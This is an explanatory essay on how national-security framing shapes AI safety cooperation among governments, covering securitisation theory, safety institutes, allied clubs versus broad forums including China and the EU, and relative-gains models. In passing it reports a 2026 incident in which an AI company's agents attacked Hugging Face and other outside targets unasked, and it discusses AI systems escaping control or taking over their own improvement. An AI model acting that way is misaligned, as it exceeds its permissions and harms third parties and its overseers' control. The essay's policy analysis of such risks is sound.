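# How national security framing shapes AI safety cooperation between governments

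## What security framing means and where governments meet on AI safety

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Governments began to do this work together in 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States announced public bodies to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. They now cooperate in pairs, in small groups of allies and in large forums that include China and the European Union. Security framing means presenting AI chiefly as a threat to the state or an asset of the state, as some officials do. Where this framing prevails, security officials and security law take precedence. There is disagreement about how far it changes who may join in the cooperation, what they share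 and what rules result.

### Two English words, often one elsewhere

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. It uses the example of a message altered in transit to show that similar problems in the two fields need different tools. If noise garbles the message, the receiver can detect the error with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. A forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender and receiver need a secret key to stop forgery.

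Policy does not follow this distinction. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon acts with intent but does not attack an AI system. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts such misuse under safety. The governments' declaration at the first summit, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), also names both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as safety risks. In this usage, AI security is the part of AI safety concerned with hostile actors, and it covers cyber attacks, weapons and the theft of models. Some governments now use "security" for the whole field. The word's scope then depends on who defines it, and experts told Axios for *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that a narrow reading could exclude concerns such as bias.

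The distinction between safety and security is also hard to translate. English is one of the few languages that make it, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, Swedish and Danish also use one word. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, so the usual Chinese translation of the word did not need to change when the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

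*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) argues that using the word *anquan* for both safety and security causes problems for engineers. It describes a hypothetical review of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every hazard they identified. That claim no longer holds if an attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and alters how the car perceives the road. If the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for an analysis of attackers. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word that suggests guarding, for security.

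The same word can express different ideas, though. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic comparison, separates two senses of the Chinese word and finds that the concepts differ across languages by more than most people would expect. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as a sign that the two countries' developers now worried about the same catastrophes. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) compares the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator issued three months later, with input from ten of the seventeen companies. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. This is good evidence that *ānquán*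 includes political control, but weaker evidence that Chinese officials do not also mean loss of control over AI, since the analysts' claim was that the word had begun to include that worry too. A diplomat who hears "we both want safe AI" therefore has to ask which risks the speaker means.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The best-known account of that change is *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who call it securitisation. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, the theory treats declaring a threat as an act with consequences of its own, like saying "I do" at a wedding. Someone with standing, typically a minister or a government, declares that the existence of something worth preserving is under threat. This is often the state, but it can be an economy, a nation's identity or a species. The declaration is only a securitising *move*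 unless an audience accepts it. That audience may be the public or only a circle of political and military leaders, and its acceptance allows the speaker to take measures that ordinary rules would forbid.

The size of a danger does not determine whether governments treat it as a security issue. Road accidents kill many more people a year than terrorism, but governments have cited terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and war.

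A minister who tells parliament that a rival's lead in AI endangers the nation's survival is making a securitizing move. The move succeeds if parliament responds by letting an agency bar foreign researchers from domestic laboratories. Security framing is a looser concept that also covers cases where officials present AI as a matter of state and assign it to the security services, even if nobody predicts the nation's end or breaks a rule.

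Scholars disagree about whether securitisation requires exceptional measures. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, points out that the 1998 book is inconsistent, since it lists emergency action as a component of securitisation but elsewhere requires only that somebody argue that there is an existential threat. She adds that democracies seldom suspend the law when they face a threat. Instead, they pass new laws, grant new powers, or use an existing security apparatus on an issue it has not handled before. By her own criterion, securitisation occurs when an actor names a threat that justifies a response, that actor or somebody under its instruction changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by that same threat. She drops the requirements for an audience and for the threat to be existential.

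Her version suits AI better in one respect, because a speech, a change of conduct and a stated reason leave public traces, while the private assent of a few officials may leave none. But it also covers a great deal, some of which other scholars would classify differently. Floyd discusses Corry's term "riskification", which covers permanent programmes to reduce vulnerability rather than exceptional measures against a threatening enemy. Routine testing of models before release seems to fit that description. Floyd rejects the category because the officials who run such a programme may well regard it as security policy, and she thinks their understanding of it should count.

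### The same model under three descriptions

Suppose a company trains a model that finds exploitable flaws in widely used software faster than programmers can repair them. (The case is invented, though the capability is not far-fetched.)

An AI model that gives break-in instructions to any customer who asks can be treated as a defective product. The fault then lies in selling it. The company hears of the problem first, then its customers and perhaps a consumer regulator. The company's engineers test the model, and outside researchers can too, under the usual terms for reporting bugs. Foreign governments are involved as fellow regulators of the same product.

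Under a public-risk framing, the capability is a danger to every hospital and power grid that runs the affected software, in any country. More people then need to know about it, including the firms and volunteers who maintain the software, cyber-defence agencies and foreign testing bodies. A government could even have reason to warn a rival, since the rival's hospitals run the same code and an attack that starts there can spread. Outside testers are welcome because more testers find more flaws.

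If a government treats a model that finds software flaws as a strategic asset, whoever holds the model can fix their own systems first and leave an adversary's vulnerable. Intelligence and defence officials are told about it, and perhaps one or two close allies. Only people with security clearance may test it, and if the government applies export controls (legal limits on passing goods or knowledge to foreigners), an engineer who discusses the results with a foreign colleague may commit an offence. The makers of the flawed software may not be told, because an attacker can't use a flaw once it has been fixed.

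The model is the same in each description, but how long the third one stays useful varies. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks and found that two Chinese models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, secrecy would protect a lead for only about that long.

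### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government body, whatever its name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Araujo and colleagues studied the first three, in the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, and found that all were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for advanced AI but no regulatory powers. Their main activity is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do, for example in cyber attacks or in chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon. They also do research, help write standards, and connect their governments with companies and other governments. Their funding differed widely in 2024, when the British institute had about £100 million and the American one had $10 million.

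Such an institute has no regulatory powers, so it gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees. The companies participating in the 2023 summit committed to independent testing, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) recount in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, but that commitment is not legally binding. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the Union's AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that the office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions.

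How much testers see also depends on consent. Black-box access lets them send the model questions and read its answers, while white-box access lets them examine its internal workings. If testers see only a version the developer has tuned to refuse dangerous requests, and not the model before that tuning, they learn little about what someone who stole the model could do after removing the refusals.

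A company that voluntarily lets testers in can set conditions on who reads the results. An institute that shares a finding with a foreign counterpart against the company's wishes risks not being invited back. Commercial confidentiality therefore limits international sharing even when national security is not at issue. Security concerns limit it further. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may carry out certain tests. The British institute describes its practice as "sharing findings with allies", which leaves out some of the people a dangerous model might harm.

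China has no exact equivalent of the institutes. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in an earlier Chinese AI Safety Network. In February 2025, Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's "self-described counterpart" to the institutes.

### Pairs, small groups and general rules

Bilateral cooperation is between two governments. Small-group cooperation is among a few governments that have chosen one another, such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The political scientist Robert Keohane defined multilateral cooperation as the coordination of policy among three or more states, a definition that also covers small groups like the Five Eyes.

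Ruggie (1992), in *Multilateralism*, objects that this is too broad. The League of the Three Emperors, a nineteenth-century pact in Bismarck's system of alliances, had three members but belonged to the older tradition of bilateral deals. Ruggie instead distinguishes multilateralism by the principles on which states order their relations, chiefly non-discrimination in trade and some form of collective defence in security. He argues that counting parties also leaves out too much, citing the economist William Diebold's point that the two-country trade agreements of Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, were "basically different" from those of Hjalmar Schacht, Hitler's economics minister.

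An AI safety forum with eleven members is not fully multilateral in Ruggie's sense if each member decides case by case whom to tell about a dangerous flaw. A rule that any government learning of such a flaw must warn every exposed country would be multilateral, even if few states had signed up so far.

The table lists the main forums. Mohanty and Bharadwaj list the founding members of the safety institutes' network, which launched in 2024, and *AI Safety Institutes* describes what institutes exchange through their two partnerships.

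| Forum | Members | US | China | EU | What members exchange | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK institutes' partnership | The two governments | Yes | No | No | Test suites, joint tests of publicly available models, staff, information on risks | No |
| UK–Canada institutes' partnership | The two governments | No | No | No | Much the same, plus computing resources | No |
| US–China talks on AI | The two governments | Yes | Yes | No | Official views on AI risk | No |
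| Five Eyes | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Yes | No | No | Intelligence; joint advice on securing AI systems | No common AI rules |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US, with the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Principles and a voluntary code for developers | No |
| Institutes' network | Founding signatories: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US, EU | Yes | No | Yes | Testing methods and resources, findings, monitoring of incidents | No |
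| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declarations, scientific assessments | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that join the treaty, including some outside Europe | Signed 2024 | No | Signed 2024 | Commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, on states that ratify; national security activities are exempt |
| United Nations | 193 states | Yes | Yes | Observer | Debates, resolutions, expert advice | No AI treaty |

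### Telling the frame from other causes

Governments share test methods and findings mostly in groups that don't include China, while the forums that include both the United States and China mainly produce statements. Several factors other than security framing could explain this pattern, and they need to be ruled out before it can be attributed to that framing.

Rivalry is the most obvious reason, apart from security framing, that governments limit cooperation. Two states that compete for power will withhold things from each other whatever their ministers call the subject, because each cares about relative gains, meaning what it gets from a deal compared with what the other side gets. Deregulatory politics can also limit cooperation, since a government that dislikes rules for business may shrink an institute's remit for that reason and find "security" a convenient word for what remains.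 Companies, too, have a commercial interest in keeping their methods private and in selling to defence ministries.

Rivalry, deregulation, trade secrecy and security framing ought to have different effects. Rivalry alone would reduce sharing with the rival but leave sharing among allies much as before, so a loss of trust between allies after a change of frame needs some further explanation. Deregulation alone should weaken all government testing, so it would not explain a pattern in which tests for cyber attack and weapons grow while work on bias disappears. Companies guarding trade secrets would want to keep out all outsiders, including their own government, whereas a security frame tends to bring in the home government and exclude foreign ones.

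The most useful evidence is therefore a case where a government changes how it describes AI and then changes its partners, or what it exchanges with them, while the technology stays the same. The technology has to stay the same because a model that has become better at breaking into computers gives officials a genuine reason to call in the security services. Floyd's third requirement, that the actor justify the new conduct by the threat it named, helps connect the change in description to the change in cooperation. It is not enough on its own, because a government with commercial motives can cite a threat just as easily.

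The British renaming shows how hard the test is to apply. The renaming left models' abilities unchanged, as the test requires. But Axios reports that in the same month the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and a new American administration had taken office only weeks earlier. Any shift in the institute's partnerships that spring therefore has at least three possible causes. Comparing two governments that describe the same model differently in the same month avoids some of this problem, though their laws will also differ, as those of Britain and the EU do. The test can also show that the security framing has so far made little difference to cooperation, as it would if a government renamed its institute and kept exchanging the same findings with the same partners.

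## The case for cooperating with trusted allies first

A government can accept that a dangerous AI model threatens people in every country and still want to work on the problem with a few trusted allies first. The knowledge most worth sharing is often useful to attackers, and each additional government that holds it increases the risk of a leak. Supporters add that small groups work better than large ones, and that a lead over China could allow more time to make AI safe.

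### When a test result is also a recipe

Suppose testers find that a model can't help plan a dangerous laboratory procedure until they split the request into harmless-looking parts and connect the model to a chemistry database. Their report has to describe what they did so that a foreign colleague can repeat the test, but the same description would let a reader who wants a weapon repeat it.

The problem extends to testers' general methods. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, because a weak test makes it look safer than it is, but the techniques they use also make the model more useful to anyone else who applies them. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, expect that safety institutes may want to withhold these techniques, along with details of how a model is built. They also say institutes can share some things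 at very low risk, such as the software for running tests, views on which models need testing, and definitions of an AI incident. The argument for secrecy therefore applies to only part of an institute's work, though that part is the closest to weapons.

Governments need vetted staff, secure networks and penalties for disclosure to share sensitive information about AI safety. Allies that already exchange intelligence have all three, and they know from long experience how well the others keep secrets. A government would have to build the same arrangement with a new partner first.

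Secrecy may protect such findings for only a few months, but supporters can argue that this is often long enough to fix the software flaws a model has found.

### What a partner's gain costs

Trust also affects what a deal is worth. The political scientist Joseph Grieco proposed a simple model of this in 1988, which one can write as follows:

value of a deal = own gain − r × (partner's gain − own gain)

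The number r measures how much a state minds its partner gaining more than it does. When r is zero, the state considers only its own gain. Grieco expected r to be higher for a long-standing adversary than for a long-standing ally.

Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that two governments are considering exchanging methods for testing AI models. The home government would gain 2, and its partner, which has more to learn, would gain 6. To value the deal, the home government takes its own gain and subtracts r times the partner's extra gain of 4. If the partner is an ally and r is 0.1, the deal is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 and the home government signs. If the partner is a rival and r is 0.8, the deal is worth 2 − 3.2 = −1.2 and the home government refuses, even though the exchange would have made its own citizens safer.

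Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to a government and 6 to its partner, and the government subtracts the gap of 4, multiplied by a weight r, from its own benefit. Security framing raises r. A ministry that sees AI as a public risk looks mainly at its own benefit, while defence officials ask what the partner could do with its larger one. The safety benefit is still 2, but the government now values the deal less and rejects it once r passes 0.5. A rise in r from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the deal barely worthwhile, and a further rise to 0.6 ends it. Relations could therefore cool for quite a while before anyone cancels an agreement.

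None of this settles whether a high r is reasonable. If the rival could turn the testing method into a method of attack, the home government is right to count much of the rival's gain as a loss. If the method would only help the rival's engineers keep control of their own models, refusing it looks like a mistake. Some of the rival's gain might even belong on the home government's side of the sum, because an accident in a foreign laboratory can spread. (The sum also changes when more than two states take part.)

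### When restricted membership pays

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal asked why some international bodies admit nearly everyone and others only a few. They answered with conjectures, two of which favour small groups.

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" conjectures that membership will be more restricted where members are strongly tempted to take the benefits and break the rules. Keeping out states that would not contribute protects the ones that do. The exchange of test results fits this description. A government that quietly passes a classified finding to its own weapons laboratory may never be caught, so the others have to rely on its reasons to comply. A close ally has stronger reasons than a state outside existing intelligence-sharing arrangements, because its partners could respond to a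 violation by cutting off intelligence on terrorism or submarines as well as on AI.

They also expect membership to be more restrictive where states are unsure of one another's intentions. Burdensome entry conditions then help screen applicants, because a state that only wants the secrets is less likely to meet them. Their third conjecture on membership is that it will be broader where states disagree over how to divide the benefits, because more members make more trades possible.

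The theory supports the allies-first view most strongly when members can keep the benefit to themselves, as they can with a secret. But outsiders benefit from protection against an engineered pathogen or a runaway AI system without joining, and any one of them with a capable enough laboratory can destroy that protection for everyone. A small club can therefore be the right body to hold dangerous findings but too small to prevent the dangers they describe.

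Snidal later helped apply this kind of reasoning to AI as a co-author of *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). He and his colleagues suggest that urgent risks may at first need smaller groups, made up of either the states at the frontier of AI or aligned states with relevant expertise. These groups would be quite different, since the first would include China. They accept that a club of aligned countries makes decisions easier, but warn that it may make other countries harder to enlist later. As a more hopeful example, they cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members adopt those standards because they see them as in their own interest.

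### An inner group within the institutes' network

The institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and two papers written beforehand proposed rules for membership. Adan and colleagues wanted three tiers. Countries with an established institute would be core members, able to vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. Associate members, whose AI safety work is at an early stage, would join working groups and see some of the material but not vote. Observers, including universities, companies and other governments, would contribute to particular projects.

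The most sensitive work would go to a smaller circle than the core. Adan and colleagues suggest keeping methods for evaluating national-security risks among institutes whose governments already share intelligence and have suitable security. They don't name the Five Eyes, and the United States has other intelligence partners. But of the ten members due in San Francisco, only Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the Five Eyes. If that were the test, the rule would mostly exclude friendly governments, including France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, even though its supporters usually defend it by pointing to China.

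Adan and colleagues also advise leaving tests before release (pre-deployment testing) to agreements between companies and individual institutes. National security is one reason, because details of an advanced model could reach a rival or a member with weak cyber defences. Their other reasons would apply even if nobody mentioned security. Companies want to choose who sees their models, and may be wary of a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. They also probably cooperate with the American and British governments partly because they are located in those countries and feel pressure from them, which the network as a whole cannot exert. So an inner group would likely exist under any framing of AI. (Whether allies in fact get the access that this view promises them is a separate matter.)

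Adan and colleagues suggest options for China between full membership and exclusion. China could become an associate member, which would allow work on shared interests without committing the other members on subjects such as human rights. The British government took a similar approach at the first AI safety summit, when it invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings. If associate membership went too far, the network could admit individual Chinese scientists or institutions as observers. Candidates include a governance institute at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built a test that covers whether AI models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Short projects would suit such partners because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

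The other paper, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank, favours admitting more countries but warns that a larger network would lose the "nimbleness" of a small group. It proposes requiring applicants to show they can contribute a minimum of expertise and capacity, and giving members who contribute more a larger say. It does not discuss Chinese membership, but China would meet an expertise requirement more easily than most applicants, so a government that wants to keep it out would have to base its case on trust.

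### A lead as time for safety work

The argument from time comes mainly from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, limit adversaries' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic similarly urged democracies not to waste their advantage in computing power. That advantage is large. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited in the paper puts Huawei's total AI computing capacity in 2026 at four per cent of Nvidia's.

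In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if slowing AI development bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He thinks proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced systems go wrong, but current models can. Under his proposal, companies in democracies would coordinate first, with help from their governments, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

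*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's rule for how far companies in democracies can slow down. They can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing by more would put China ahead.

The estimated American lead over China is shorter than this argument needs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The article adds two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before release. Nine months is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so by his own rule the rest of the time has to come from a larger lead or an agreement with China. He favours steps that would enlarge the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic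 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

ChinaTalk offers the best reply, which is that Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories close roughly half of it through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If American companies waited six more months to release each new model, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

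That reply works best for delayed releases, which would give testers longer with each finished model but would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. Amodei's fears are largely about what happens there, such as AI systems helping to build their successors and the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets without being asked to. Limits on computing power or automated research would address those fears more directly, and the ChinaTalk piece predicts that such limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

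### Whether the lead would go on safety or speed

Governments with a lead in AI can choose to slow down, but they may prefer to use the lead to get further ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

Companies have their own reasons to keep advancing AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

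His answer is to constrain the leaders. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have the kind of access employees have, and he proposes legislation that would require such evaluators and set speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. This is a serious reply because it doesn't depend on a leader's good intentions. But he also concedes the objection, because if the law has to force a leader to use its lead for safety, the lead alone was not making AI safer.

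Another difficulty is that the leading country's own AI projects may not be safe. Bauschard quotes Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run alignment risks (the risk that AI systems act against their makers' intentions) "that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet the incident that changed Amodei's mind happened at an American company, and he says that similar but less severe ones have happened at others, including his own. Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. The risk of deliberate misuse by a hostile government is a much stronger reason to seek a lead than the risk of losing control of AI.

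### How exclusion looks from Beijing

Chinese commentators have read the plan as containment. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut the country out of global AI governance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A state newspaper could be expected to say this, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept. Some outside China make a related complaint. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, calls it unrealistic to expect China at the negotiating table after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

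Bauschard sees a worse possibility, in which Beijing comes to believe that American companies are close to a decisive advantage and acts against Taiwan or disrupts American AI work before the advantage becomes permanent. By this argument, a bigger lead can make the leading country less safe, while the allies-first view depends on a lead making it safer.

Amodei replies that a lead and an agreement are compatible. In his second essay, he asks the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he applauds the White House for setting up a line for reporting AI incidents to Beijing. The tiered network would be another way to keep talking, since a Chinese laboratory could have an observer's seat without seeing classified findings. It would not remove the complaint about technological barriers, however, because that complaint concerns chips, and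 supporters rely on chip controls to preserve the lead. They might lose little by widening the invitation to the testing network, but an offer on chips would reduce the time they hope to gain.

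## The case for forums that include China and the EU

A laboratory can cause a disaster whether or not its government belongs to a safety agreement. That is the main reason to bring China into AI safety cooperation, however little other governments trust it. The EU matters because most frontier developers want to sell there, even though few are based there. Supporters of broad forums also argue that rivalry matters less when many states take part, and that officials who describe AI as a race with China make a real race more likely.

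### The risk that an absent developer leaves in place

A world free of AI catastrophes is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it and one country's benefit takes nothing from another's. How hard it is to supply such a good depends on how countries' efforts combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes goods that a single country can supply from "weakest links", which depend on the states that contribute least. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem because it fails if any country fails (Anomaly, 2009).

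Smallpox shows how much can depend on one country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. According to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, the disease would still exist if nobody had isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts, no matter how well every other country had done.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the same reasoning to AI, because unsafe development in one jurisdiction can endanger all others. They also point out that some safety work is more like the asteroid case. A single laboratory might discover how to prove that a model will behave safely, and a small group of allies could fund that search. But the discovery would protect people only if careless developers used it too.

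An invented example gives a sense of the size of the problem. Two allied developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, and a third developer, outside the alliance, has a 5% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

joint risk = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 6.9%

| Change | Joint yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
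| Both allies halve their risks | 5.9% |
| Both allies eliminate their risks | 5.0% |
| The outsider cuts its risk by a fifth, to 4% | 5.9% |
| The outsider halves its risk | 4.4% |

Even if the allies were perfectly safe, the outsider would still pose a 5% risk. A wide forum that persuaded the outsider to cut its risk from 5% to 4% would achieve about as much as an alliance that halved the risk from both its members. So a wide forum can be worth having even if it is fairly ineffective.

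The example is not a pure weakest-link case, because the allies' efforts reduce the total risk. It also assumes that the outsider is the careless one. If one of the allies had the 5% risk and the outsider only 1%, halving the allies' risks would reduce the total to 4.0%, while halving the outsider's would reduce it only to 6.4%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for real companies, and the Hugging Face attack involved an American developer's agents. The example therefore supports only the weaker claim that leaving out any leading developer leaves its share of the risk in place, and that this share could be most of the total.

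The other assumption is that joining a forum would change how the outsider behaves. There is some reason for hope, because a country that neglects a weakest-link good also harms itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least when the outcome depended on the smallest contribution and most when it depended on the largest, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But players in an experiment know the rules and the payoffs. A government may think that an AI catastrophe is unlikely or that getting ahead is worth the risk, in which case it lacks this incentive to contribute.

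### Relative gains among more than two states

Duncan Snidal made an argument for wide forums, although his later work on institutions supports restricted membership in some circumstances. The allies-first argument was based on two governments, each watching what the other gained from a deal. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) accepts that this concern impedes cooperation between two states but finds that it matters much less with more than two competitors.

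The simplest case is a state that cares only about its standing, so it values a deal at its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. An exchange of testing methods gives the home government 2 and its partner 6 (these figures are also invented).

- In a world of two states, the deal is worth 2 − 6 = −4. Refusing is worth 0, so the home government refuses.
- In a world of five states, three of them gain nothing from the deal. The average gain of the other four is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so the deal is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the home government accepts. It has fallen behind its partner but moved ahead of everybody else.
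- If it refuses anyway, the partner can make the same exchange with one of the other three. The others then gain 8 between them, or 2 on average, and the home government is at −2.

Refusal was the safe choice with two states, but with five it can leave a government behind the states that did cooperate.

This result depends on the home government worrying equally about every other state's gains. American officials worry more about China's progress in AI than about Singapore's. If the home government gives its partner's gain a weight of w and the three bystanders gain nothing, the deal is worth 2 − 6w, which is negative when w is above one third. Snidal partly allows for this, saying that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*,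 goes further and argues that the analysis rests on two inaccurate assumptions. For AI, then, France, Japan or Singapore has a good reason to work with both powers, but Washington and Beijing have a much weaker reason to work with each other.

Another of Snidal's findings may be more relevant to the United States and China. Even between two states, relative gains matter much less if the underlying problem is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other side does. Disease eradication is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each country wants to do its part if all the others do theirs. If preventing an AI catastrophe works the same way, the two powers have less to fear from each other's gains. But Blomquist and colleagues suspect that it often is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that spends on safety fears that its rival will spend on offensive AI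 instead. Much depends on how far the safety measure would set a competitor back. A warning about an accident would set it back little, while a six-month pause in training could set it back a lot.

### Market access and a say in the rules

The EU can offer a law backed by a large market, which neither an intelligence alliance nor a voluntary testing network has. The AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the European market, wherever they are based, so a Californian or Chinese company must either comply or give up those sales.

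Some companies will then find it easiest to follow the European rule everywhere, a tendency that scholars call the Brussels effect. The effect should be stronger for rules about training and testing models than for rules about what a chatbot refuses to do, because a developer can easily adjust refusals for users in one region but is unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe. If tests for the European release show that the model can help make a pathogen, the developer will know that the model it sells elsewhere can too.

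European rules have less influence over models that companies use only internally, and some of the most worrying incidents have occurred during internal use. The EU AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that treats its most capable models as defence assets can therefore put some of their uses outside the EU's reach, so security framing makes cooperation with the EU harder.

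Market access can also draw in states that would rather stay out. Anomaly recounts Barrett's comparison of two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, threatened non-signatories with trade sanctions once enough countries had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that Montreal was much cheaper to comply with, because good substitutes existed for the banned chemicals. By that comparison, a requirement to test AI models before sale could spread as the ozone rules did, but a limit on how fast companies develop models would face the same resistance as limits on carbon.

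Governments outside the AI frontier have a different claim to a place in these forums. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, and they are being asked to follow rules written by the countries with the large developers. A country that had no part in a rule has less reason to enforce it, and may prefer to attract developers who want to avoid it. Blomquist and colleagues call this "regulatory flight". Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, argued at a 2026 AI summit in India that inclusion and objective evidence build trust. But inclusion alone gives a small country little influence over a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Blomquist and colleagues warn that it may also make the few companies and states that can do most about AI safety feel less accountable, if safety becomes everyone's responsibility.

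### Whether talk of a race produces one

Some researchers object to the allies-first case because it describes AI development as a race. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that this description is dangerous whether or not a race exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, explains that it turns a shared research project into a contest, which makes precautions seem like obstacles and cooperation less likely.

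The mechanism works only if neither government can see into the other's laboratories. When one announces that it must win, the other infers that its rival wants dominance, so it spends more and tests less. The first then cites that response as proof that it was right. AI may be especially prone to this because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Officials therefore have to rely more on what their rivals say. If the resulting haste doubled every risk in the earlier example, to 2%, 2% and 10%, the joint risk would rise from 6.9% to 13.6%.

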